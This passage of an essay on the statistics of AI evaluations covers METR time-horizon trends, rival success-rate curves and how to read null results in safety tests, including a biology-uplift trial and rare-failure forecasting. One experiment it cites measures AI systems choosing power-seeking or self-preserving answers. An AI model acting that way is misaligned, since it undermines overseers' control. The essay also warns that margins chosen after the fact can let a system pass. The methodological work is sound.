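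The researchers first fitted each curve to systems released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. They added one system at a time, refitting and predicting again, until they reached the end of the data. They had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by the curves' prediction errors over the following six months. This procedure is much closer to real forecasting than leave-one-out cross-validation is.

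Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems did best overall on three of four measures: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning systems had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But several accelerating curves came close on each measure, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. It tested the rankings by removing individual systems or blocks of data and checking whether the top-ranked fit changed. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

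On the fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single line did best. WeirdML allows systems only five attempts and no outside tools, and it covers only about a year of systems from before reasoning training, which is too little to detect a bend reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

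The winning model also benefited from hindsight. An analyst in January 2024 could have fitted a quadratic or a hyperbola, but would have had no reason to divide systems into reasoning and non-reasoning ones. The researchers fitted each curve without the later data, but they already knew those data when they chose which curves to test.

If reasoning caused the change, the bend should come no earlier than September 2024, when o1-preview appeared. Epoch AI dates the bend in METR's horizons to October 2024, which fits, but Korenblit dates it to early 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* says the faster trend began in February or March 2024 and includes several non-reasoning systems in it. These estimates use largely the same data but differ by about eight months, which suggests that the bend cannot be dated precisely enough from these data to identify its cause.

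The agreement between the index and the time horizons may be weaker evidence of faster AI progress than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the faster growth in both could be an artifact of how researchers measure AI systems. Benchmark designers choose tasks with current systems in mind, and developers train for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. A change in either practice could make several measures grow faster at the same time. A stronger check would use tasks that researchers fixed before 2024 and developers did not target.

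The post also argues that the index's nearly straight line and METR's exponential are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. A METR employee explains how this can happen in a comment under *How to game the METR plot*. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, so each doubling of length covers about the same number of tasks. Each doubling of a system's horizon therefore adds about the same number of passed tasks, so steady gains in overall score become exponential gains in horizon. METR's logistic success curve does not cause the exponential trend, which also appears with other curves.

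Plotting time horizons on a logarithmic axis turns an exponential into a straight line but does not change the date by which the trend predicts AI will complete month-long tasks. Two analysts who disagree about whether to call progress linear or exponential may make the same forecasts, and then no future result could settle their disagreement. But the curves in the reanalysis make different forecasts, as do the sigmoid and METR's trend.

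### Data that would separate the shapes

A slowdown is harder to detect early if the curve takes longer to level off. Suppose each system's horizon varies around the trend by a factor of about 1.5, and the early growth rate is known exactly. When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, and an evaluator would need about 60 systems for an average gap of that size to exceed two standard errors. When it has reached half its ceiling, two systems would be enough. An evaluator can therefore rule out low ceilings fairly soon but can learn little about a ceiling ten times higher than today's horizons.

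Acceleration also takes time to detect. If horizons double three times a year, they grow by a factor of 64 in two years. If they double three times in the first year and four in the second, they grow by a factor of 128. That twofold difference is no larger than METR's usual uncertainty about a single system. With five doublings in the third year, the accelerating trend would be eight times higher than the steady one and much easier to distinguish from it. Measuring every system on the same tasks helps because, as Kwa and colleagues note, an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the horizons together and affects the slope less.

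The forecasts in the reanalysis allow a more direct test. A system with a month-long horizon before March 2028 would fall outside the 95% interval for steady exponential growth. If none had appeared by the end of October 2028, that would count against the quadratic curve, and if there were still none by June 2029, that would count against all three curves that keep rising. A release in the middle of 2028 would not distinguish between those three curves.

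To carry out that test, evaluators need many more long tasks with measured human times. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours, the range that included the leading systems' horizons for most of 2025. A statistician who works with METR wrote, in a comment on the reanalysis, that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. METR relied on estimates for the rest. Among tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If estimates for the longest tasks are too high or too low on average, the growth of horizons could seem to speed up or slow down as systems reach those tasks.

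If something other than reasoning sped up progress in 2024, non-reasoning systems released since then should also have improved faster. Epoch AI later found that the best reasoning systems have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning systems. This favours reasoning as the explanation, but non-reasoning systems may also lag because developers now put most of their effort into reasoning systems. Training otherwise similar systems with and without reasoning, and testing both on the same tasks, would separate the two explanations better than fitting another trend line.

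## How does an AI system's success fall as tasks get longer?

Every time horizon in the previous section came from a curve of success rate against task length. At least three formulas for that curve fit METR's results about equally well. They predict similar success rates for tasks near the 50% horizon, but different rates for much shorter or much longer tasks. The choice of formula therefore matters to a company that needs a system to succeed 99 times in 100, because that success rate falls among the much shorter tasks.

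### Three formulas and the reasons for them

METR's logistic curve is equivalent to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the slope. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve a convenient form with no account of how problem-solving breaks down.

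The online post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that the hardest step of a task decides the outcome. In its model, the system and the task each get a set of random numbers from the same distribution, with more numbers for a more capable system or a longer task. The system succeeds if it has the largest number. Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so a system with 60 numbers completes a task with 20 numbers 60 times in 80. If a task's count is proportional to its length t, the probability of success is p = h/(h + t), where h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is a logistic curve in ln t with a slope of exactly 1. METR's fitted slopes for 14 AI systems ran from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. The post notes that errors in the measured task lengths would flatten the curve in this way.

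Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the constant-risk curve that served earlier as a rival for the 60 tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies it to minutes of human work:

p = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. It describes a task made of many steps, each of which the system must get right. A one-hour task is then exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

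Ord judged by eye that this curve fitted about as well as the logistic, and called for a formal comparison. With no slope to adjust, it makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every system. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes, give 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The curve does worse for the human professionals, who succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant risk would leave them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.)

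The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive, adds a shape parameter k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The risk per minute, which statisticians call the hazard, is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is below 1, the risk falls during a task, perhaps because a system that gets through the start has understood what to do. An accumulation of small mistakes could make it rise instead, which corresponds to k above 1. Ord's curve is the special case k = 1, where the risk is constant. The logistic and Weibull curves are not nested, meaning that neither is a special case of the other.

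### A one-hour horizon under each curve

The table compares the curves for a system with a 50% horizon of one hour. METR reports an average slope of about 0.6 on its original tasks, using base-2 logarithms. This corresponds to a slope of 0.87 in the formula above.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 5.9% |
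| Logistic, slope 0.87 | 12 minutes | 18 seconds | 8.3% |
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.0015% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 2.6% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. If the system attempted 1,000 different 16-hour tasks, the expected number of successes would be between 26 and 83 under three of the curves, while under constant hazard it would almost certainly have none.

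### A tied comparison and Ord's change of view

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted logistic and Weibull curves to METR's results for AI systems and compared them by BIC. BIC favoured the Weibull for seven systems and the logistic for seven others. A joint model of all the systems slightly favoured the logistic. Both curves have two parameters, so their BIC penalties are equal and BIC favours whichever curve has the higher likelihood, even if the difference is tiny.

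The two curves gave nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. At higher success rates, Hamilton found Weibull horizons shorter than logistic ones, by a factor of 10 at one rate and 100 at another. His post lists both rates as 99.9%, but the first was probably 99%, because Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99% when discussing the same analysis. The factor depends on the fitted parameters. For the Weibull curve in the table and the logistic curve with slope 0.87, it is about 6 at 99% and 19 at 99.9%.

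Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every system, and this changed Ord's mind. A closer fit alone would not have persuaded him, because, as he notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), a Weibull curve includes constant hazard as a special case and so can't fit worse. Most systems had a k near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. If a person and an AI system both had a one-hour horizon, those values would give the person a 14% chance of success on a 16-hour task and the system 2.6%. On a one-minute task, the system would have the better chance, at 94% compared with the person's 86%.

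The Weibull and the logistic fit the data equally well, so Ord slightly prefers the Weibull only because he finds it more plausible in advance. Someone who believes that a task's hardest step decides the outcome could just as reasonably prefer the logistic. Ord's broader conclusion, that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, does not depend on that choice.

### Whether the risk really falls during a task

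A Weibull shape below 1 can mean that an AI system's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. The same curve can also arise when the risk is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours. A system would complete 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks instead had the same constant risk of failure, a system that completed 55% of one-hour tasks would complete 30% of two-hour tasks and 9% of four-hour tasks. The overall rate falls more slowly in the mixed case because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

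Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture. If the risk within each task instead follows a Weibull pattern, any k at least as large as the logistic slope can produce the same curve. More data of the same kind would not show how risk changes within a task, since even a perfectly measured success curve with a slope of 0.8 is compatible with falling, constant and rising risks. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant risk and varied difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the values that persuaded Ord.

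Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes during the task, which the success curve alone cannot. If the risk is constant within each task, a system should pass two independent attempts at a one-hour task exactly as often as it passes one attempt at a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. In the invented mixture, both rates are 38%. If the risk fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so the matching single task would be longer than two hours, whereas a rising risk would make it shorter.

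For OpenAI's GPT-5 on METR's original suite, Zhao estimates that the matching task is only 1.23 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.45. The intervals for all five leading systems on that suite lay entirely below 2, which would mean a rising risk. On the newer suite, Zhao could compare attempts from separate batches for five systems, and the intervals for three of them lay entirely below 2. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of ten intervals did. No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above 2.

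These results undermine the claim that risk falls during a task, but they don't show that it rises. If a hidden factor makes attempts at the same task succeed or fail together, the matching length will also look too short. METR's suite also never contains the same task at several lengths, so long tasks may be harder per minute from the start, in which case the risk need not rise as the system works.

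*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to the needed experiment because it tests nine systems on the same families of tasks at different lengths. By AIC, a constant chance of failure per step fits best in 28 of 36 combinations of system and task family. In the other eight, performance stays high up to some length and then collapses. But the paper compared constant risk only with that kind of threshold and a straight line. A Weibull curve might have fit better than all three, so the 28 results are weak evidence that the risk is exactly constant.

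A user who only wants to know how often a system will complete a new four-hour task can ignore this dispute, because the average success rate is the same whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters to a developer deciding whether to add checks late in a long task or to find out which tasks the system can't do at all.

### METR's comparison of curves

METR compared its logistic curve with a wider range of rival models in its March 2026 note. The main worry was that failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%.

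METR demonstrated the effect by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Results on tasks that take people a few minutes or less can therefore change an estimate of how well the system handles tasks that take them a day.

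The alternatives included a logistic curve with the same slope for all systems, a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success, a Cauchy curve and a Weibull curve. METR also tried fits that minimise squared error and methods with no fixed formula, such as a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other systems varied less, because their horizons were further from the longest tasks in the suite.

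When METR tested models on held-out task families, the one that gave every system the same slope predicted best. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope part of the way towards the average, and the harder it pulled, the better the predictions became. In September 2026, its tracking page still described a separate logistic curve for each system. The Weibull, the standard logistic and several other models performed about equally well in the test, so held-out prediction separates the Weibull from the standard logistic no better than Hamilton's BIC did.

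METR's figures for Opus 4.6 let us compare three curves on real data. The 99% horizons below are extrapolated from each curve's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for errors in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes | about 20 seconds | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | about 2 minutes | 7.9 hours |
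| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes | about 8 seconds | 6.8 hours |

Changing only the slope of the logistic curve makes the 99% horizon about six times longer. The curve with the shortest 50% horizon has the longest 99% horizon, so no single correction would make all the estimates more cautious.

The last column comes from a technique that adds noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to zero noise. With this correction, the three curves agree to within 15%, which suggests that much of their disagreement at 50% came from errors in the lengths. METR warns against relying on the exact figures. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

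The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. Using only tasks that METR had kept private reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.2 hours, largely because the system did very well on a few public AI research tasks.

### A shared curve with a flexible shape

METR had also tried flexible curves fitted to each system separately, which did not beat the shared-slope logistic. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope and let all 26 AI systems share one flexible shape as well. Their Model 1 is

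log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where each system has its own ability α, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. They assume only that f is smooth and never decreases. With f(x) = x, the formula becomes the shared-slope logistic.

Their Model 2 is an item-response model, a type that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, equal to f(log₂ t) plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. To predict success on a new task of a given length, it averages over the difficulties such a task might have.

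Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used the log score, the Brier score and two scores that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They calculated each score in three ways, for 12 measures in total: weighting all tasks equally, weighting all families equally, and using METR's compromise between the two. Both models had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. The shared-slope logistic had beaten METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12.

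Each of these comparisons has 80% and 95% intervals based on differences between families, and Nguyen and Fithian claim an improvement only in the point estimates. For most individual systems, the 95% interval for the difference between Model 2 and the logistic includes zero. The 12 measures also reuse the same results, so 12 wins are much weaker evidence than 12 independent wins.

In both fitted models, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Outside this range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. An AI system therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

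The flat region changes the estimates most for systems with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so METR's headline figures for recent systems depend little on this correction. Comparisons with systems from the time of GPT-4 depend on it more.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, reproduce METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons they estimated themselves match METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

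### Why repeated attempts are not independent

Task length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular system. If a system can't use a program that a task requires, it will probably fail all eight attempts, however short the task is. This helps explain why 83% of the results in METR's data are unanimous, when independent attempts would give about 60%.

Model 2 allows for this with a correlation between attempts at the same task. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on tasks of some length and difficulty. Eight independent attempts would all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen 39% of the time, and the eight attempts would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The model therefore gives less weight to tasks that a system has attempted many times.

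### Murphy diagrams

The log score and the Brier score each summarize a whole curve in one number, so a curve with the best average score can still give a poor 80% horizon. A Murphy diagram shows how well each part of the curve performs. Each threshold q represents a user who gives the system a task only if the predicted probability of success exceeds q. The user loses q for each attempted task that the system fails and 1 − q for each skipped task that it would have passed. When q is 0.8, a failure adds four times as much loss as a missed success. The diagram plots the total loss for every q from 0 to 1.

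Every proper scoring rule for pass-or-fail results is a weighted combination of these losses, and the Brier score is twice the area under the curve. If one model has the lower loss at every threshold, it also scores better under every proper scoring rule.

Which of models A and B from the earlier 60-task example is better depends on the user's threshold. For the medium tasks, A predicts a 50% chance of success and B predicts 60%. The system solved 11 of the 20. At a threshold of 0.52, a user of A skips those tasks and loses 5.28, while a user of B attempts them and loses 4.68. At 0.58, the users make the same choices, but A's loss is 4.62 and B's is 5.22, so the lines cross between these two thresholds. At 0.99, neither user attempts anything, and the two losses are equal.

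When predicted success falls with length, attempting only tasks whose predicted success exceeds q means attempting only tasks shorter than the q-horizon. Two curves therefore lead to different decisions, and so to different losses at q, only on tasks with lengths between their q-horizons. An evaluator choosing between 99% horizons of 8 seconds and 2 minutes for Opus 4.6 needs results on tasks in that range, and results on four-hour tasks would not help, however many there were.

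In Nguyen and Fithian's diagram, the shared-slope logistic does worse than their models at nearly every threshold above 0.4. They averaged their horizon scores over thresholds from 0.45 to 0.55 and from 0.75 to 0.85, because a score at a single threshold is noisy. Neither range includes the 0.99 threshold needed to test a 99% horizon.

### Horizon claims that survive a change of curve

Rankings of AI systems mostly stay the same whichever curve is fitted. On the Project Euler problems, the exponential and logistic curves gave very similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of curve also has fairly little effect on a 50% horizon when the suite contains plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Even for Opus 4.6, the choice of curve mattered less than METR's usual uncertainty about its sample of tasks.

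Gaps in the data can still make the 50% horizon depend on which formula is fitted. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of tasks that took people between one and two hours and none that took between two and four. The logistic curve can't fall that abruptly, and it put the horizon at 59 minutes. A curve that could drop sharply would have put it closer to two hours.

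When success depends only weakly on task length, any horizon estimate is sensitive to small errors. METR left benchmarks out of its main comparison of different domains if, for most systems, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At a factor of 1.28, the 80% horizon would be about 1/47 of the 50% horizon, and a small error in the factor would change it greatly.

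Claims about 80% horizons are less certain than METR's factor of two suggests. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* calculates the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two ways. It was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks chosen at random, because hard tasks pull the average down. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

The post first described METR's estimate as applying to tasks of average difficulty. Its author withdrew that description after two people who work on the METR analysis replied that a curve fitted to all tasks already reflects their varied difficulty. One of them had built a similar model that also averaged over difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that the post's figures were so low because it treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences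 in difficulty. Analysts who agree on what an 80% horizon means can still get very different answers, so a report that gives one should state how it treats variation between tasks of equal length.

A 99% horizon extrapolated from METR's current data reflects the chosen curve more than the system. Some of this uncertainty would be easy to reduce with more very short tasks. For a system with a one-hour horizon, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts failure on 2% of ten-second tasks, and the logistic with slope 0.87 predicts 0.6%. Reaching an expected likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct curve would take about 300 different tasks of that length if the Weibull were right, and about 440 if the logistic were. METR's newer suite includes a set of 66 very short tasks.

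Even then, ten-second tasks may differ in kind from the work a company wants to automate, so a curve that outperforms its rivals on them could mispredict success on ten-minute tasks. To make a claim about ten-minute tasks without choosing a curve, the company can test the system on many of them. If the system passed about 300 different tasks without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that the system's success rate on such tasks was above 99%.

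## What can a safety evaluation conclude when it finds no clear effect?

Many safety evaluations test for a harmful effect, such as AI help that makes a dangerous task easier. Failing to reject a null baseline shows only that the results are compatible with no effect. They may be almost as compatible with an effect large enough to matter, so a result that isn't statistically significant is not enough to conclude that the risk is low. The evaluator has to fit a rival model with an effect of that size to find out how compatible the results are with it.

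### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI systems help novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five tasks with harmless materials. The tasks model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

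The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759. It is this high because the test was one-sided, designed to detect only better performance in the AI group, and that group did slightly worse. The AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

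Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small given the success rates they found. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%, respectively. At the actual rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

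Likelihood ratios show that the nine successes provide little evidence about how much AI helps. The hypothesis that AI help doubles success does not specify the success rate without AI, so each hypothesis gets the base rate that best fits the results. If AI makes no difference, the best common rate is 9/153, or 5.9%. If AI doubles success, the best rates are 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. The results are 2.6 times as probable under no uplift as under doubling, but only 1.4 times as probable under no uplift as under a 40% increase in the success rate. By Royall's standards, neither ratio is even fairly strong evidence.

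Fixing the base rate in advance would have given a misleading answer. The results are about 300 million times as probable if both groups had an 18.8% success rate as under the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. That ratio is so large because the tasks were much harder than expected, which is little evidence about whether AI helps. If AI made no difference, a study with fitted base rates would need about 410 people in each group to reach an expected ratio of 20 to 1 against doubling.

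After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio is below 1. The estimate is higher than the raw ratio because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, and the AI group did better on four of them. In cell culture, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

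Pooling is a reasonable way to use sparse data, but it assumes that AI help has related effects on different tasks. The researchers chose this model from four candidates by leave-one-out cross-validation. But an estimate for a new task depends on how much the effect varies between tasks, and five tasks provide little information about that variation.

The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. People who reach a late step in a task have also completed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are far from independent and are weaker evidence than the count suggests. Still, the pooled estimate and the intermediate steps both suggest a modest benefit. A report that gave only the p-value of 0.759 would leave out this evidence.

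### Equivalence tests and the choice of margin

Equivalence testing is a standard frequentist way to support a claim that an effect is absent or small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers specify the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether they can reject effects at least that large. His procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. A safety evaluator usually needs only one of them, because the danger is that AI help makes novices more successful. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that the one-sided version is also called a non-inferiority test.

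The margin is the smallest effect that would matter. The table applies three possible margins to the laboratory trial, using the same type of calculation as the published interval.

| Margin for uplift | Best-fitting rates, internet and AI | p-value against uplift at least this large | Likelihood ratio, no uplift to this uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 4.9% and 6.8% | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 3.9% and 7.8% | 0.07 | 2.6 |
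| 3 times | 2.9% and 8.6% | 0.01 | 7.2 |

At the 5% level, the trial rules out uplifts above about 2.2 times. It could therefore support a claim that mid-2025 AI systems did not triple novices' success, but it does not rule out a doubling. If AI truly made no difference, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing these results can pick 2.5 and report that the system passed. Evaluators therefore need to record the margin and the reason for it before the trial. They also need to state what the margin applies to. If AI help multiplies success by 1.4 on each of three independent steps, it multiplies success on the whole sequence by about 2.7, so a margin that looks strict for one step may be lax for the sequence.

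Evaluators have to justify a margin by the harm an increase could cause, because statistics cannot supply that justification. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add 66 successes per 1,000 attempts, while doubling a rate of 0.1% would add one. Whether either increase is tolerable depends on how many people would try and what a success would do. Even a narrow interval would apply only to the AI systems and users in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems and more practised users may do better.

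Developers can also put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that AI system, says it is hard to say with full confidence whether the system could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic treats the system as if it could and applies the corresponding safeguards, so an inconclusive trial does not lower the protections.

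Evaluators can also misread an unclear result as a sign of danger. In September 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in which two teams of plant pathology specialists and three teams of general microbiologists worked with Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concluded that the model's help largely made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

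There are only ten ways to place two specialist teams in a ranking of five, so even if the specialists had taken the top two places, a one-sided rank test would have given a p-value of 0.10. Because the test could not have found a significant difference, the lack of one does not show that the gap had closed. The exercise had other evidence that the system was useful. For example, seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

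### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

An evaluation that finds no failures has a similar problem. If an AI system gives a safe answer to each of 1,000 test queries, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 0.3%. A deployment with a million similar queries could still produce nearly 3,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from the same number of queries. An AI system can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. The researchers estimate p for every test query, either from the probabilities the system assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers. They then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

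Their method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It assumes that among the highest-scoring queries the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. To forecast the worst query in a million, they find the score at which the line gives S = 1/1,000,000 and convert that score back into a probability.

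The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum approaches one of three shapes. The tail of one, the Gumbel distribution, gives this line. Of the other two, one has a heavier tail and the other has an upper limit. Jones and colleagues support the Gumbel shape by analogy with scaling laws and by the success of its forecasts, but leave testing the other shapes to future work.

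That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has tested 1,000 queries and found that p exceeds one in a million for 1% of them and one in 10,000 for 0.1%. The next table shows four tails that agree exactly at both points but differ in how much the score rises with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Tail | Further rises in score | p, worst 1 in 1,000 | p, worst 1 in 10,000 | p, worst 1 in 1,000,000 |
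|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Halve each time | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Log-normal | Shrink slowly | 0.01% | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| Gumbel | Stay the same | 0.01% | 0.22% | 6.5% |
| Heavier | Grow by half each time | 0.01% | 0.66% | 60% |

For one query in a million, the probability p of a harmful answer is at least 0.16% under one tail and at least 60% under another. Noisy data would make these tails even harder to tell apart in a real evaluation. If the Gumbel tail were exactly right, the highest p among 1,000 sampled queries would fall between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 490 in only 80% of samples.

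Jones and colleagues compared their method with one rival, a log-normal model, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal and so the scores follow a normal curve. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitted both models to between 100 and 1,000 queries, and checked the forecasts against much larger sets of queries. The figures below are their average logarithmic errors converted into factors.

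| Forecast quantity | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the larger set | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The log-normal also erred more often in the dangerous direction, underestimating the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel tail. A small error in a tail can become much larger when an evaluator estimates how common dangerous queries are. In the invented example, the Gumbel and log-normal forecasts for the worst query in a million differ only by a factor of three, but one query in 2.6 million has a p above 10% under the Gumbel tail, compared with one in 170 million under the log-normal.

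This comparison favours the Gumbel method partly because the researchers fitted the log-normal to all the scores but the Gumbel tail only to the top ten. Ordinary queries therefore determine most of the log-normal's forecast, even though they may provide little information about the worst ones. The researchers chose this contrast to test whether concentrating on the extremes helps, and it clearly does. The results do not show that the Gumbel shape would beat either of the other extreme-value shapes, or a log-normal fitted to the same ten scores.

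The winner's errors are also large for a safety forecast. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The method does not yet give uncertainty estimates, so a developer could not tell whether a single forecast was off by more than a factor of ten.

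The forecasts were better in a more realistic but smaller test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%. Another experiment tested whether different instructions would lead a system to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The Gumbel tail again did better on individual questions, but when the researchers combined questions into sets of ten, the two methods had similar errors in forecasting the highest value.

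None of these tests went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The researchers suggest that billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the four tails in the example move further apart with each factor of ten. In every test, the small and large sets also came from the same source. Attackers who adapt their queries to a system could find failures that no tail fitted to the earlier queries would predict.

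### How Anthropic tests for a doubling of its research pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A system crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. In July 2026 it reported no such doubling and concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold.

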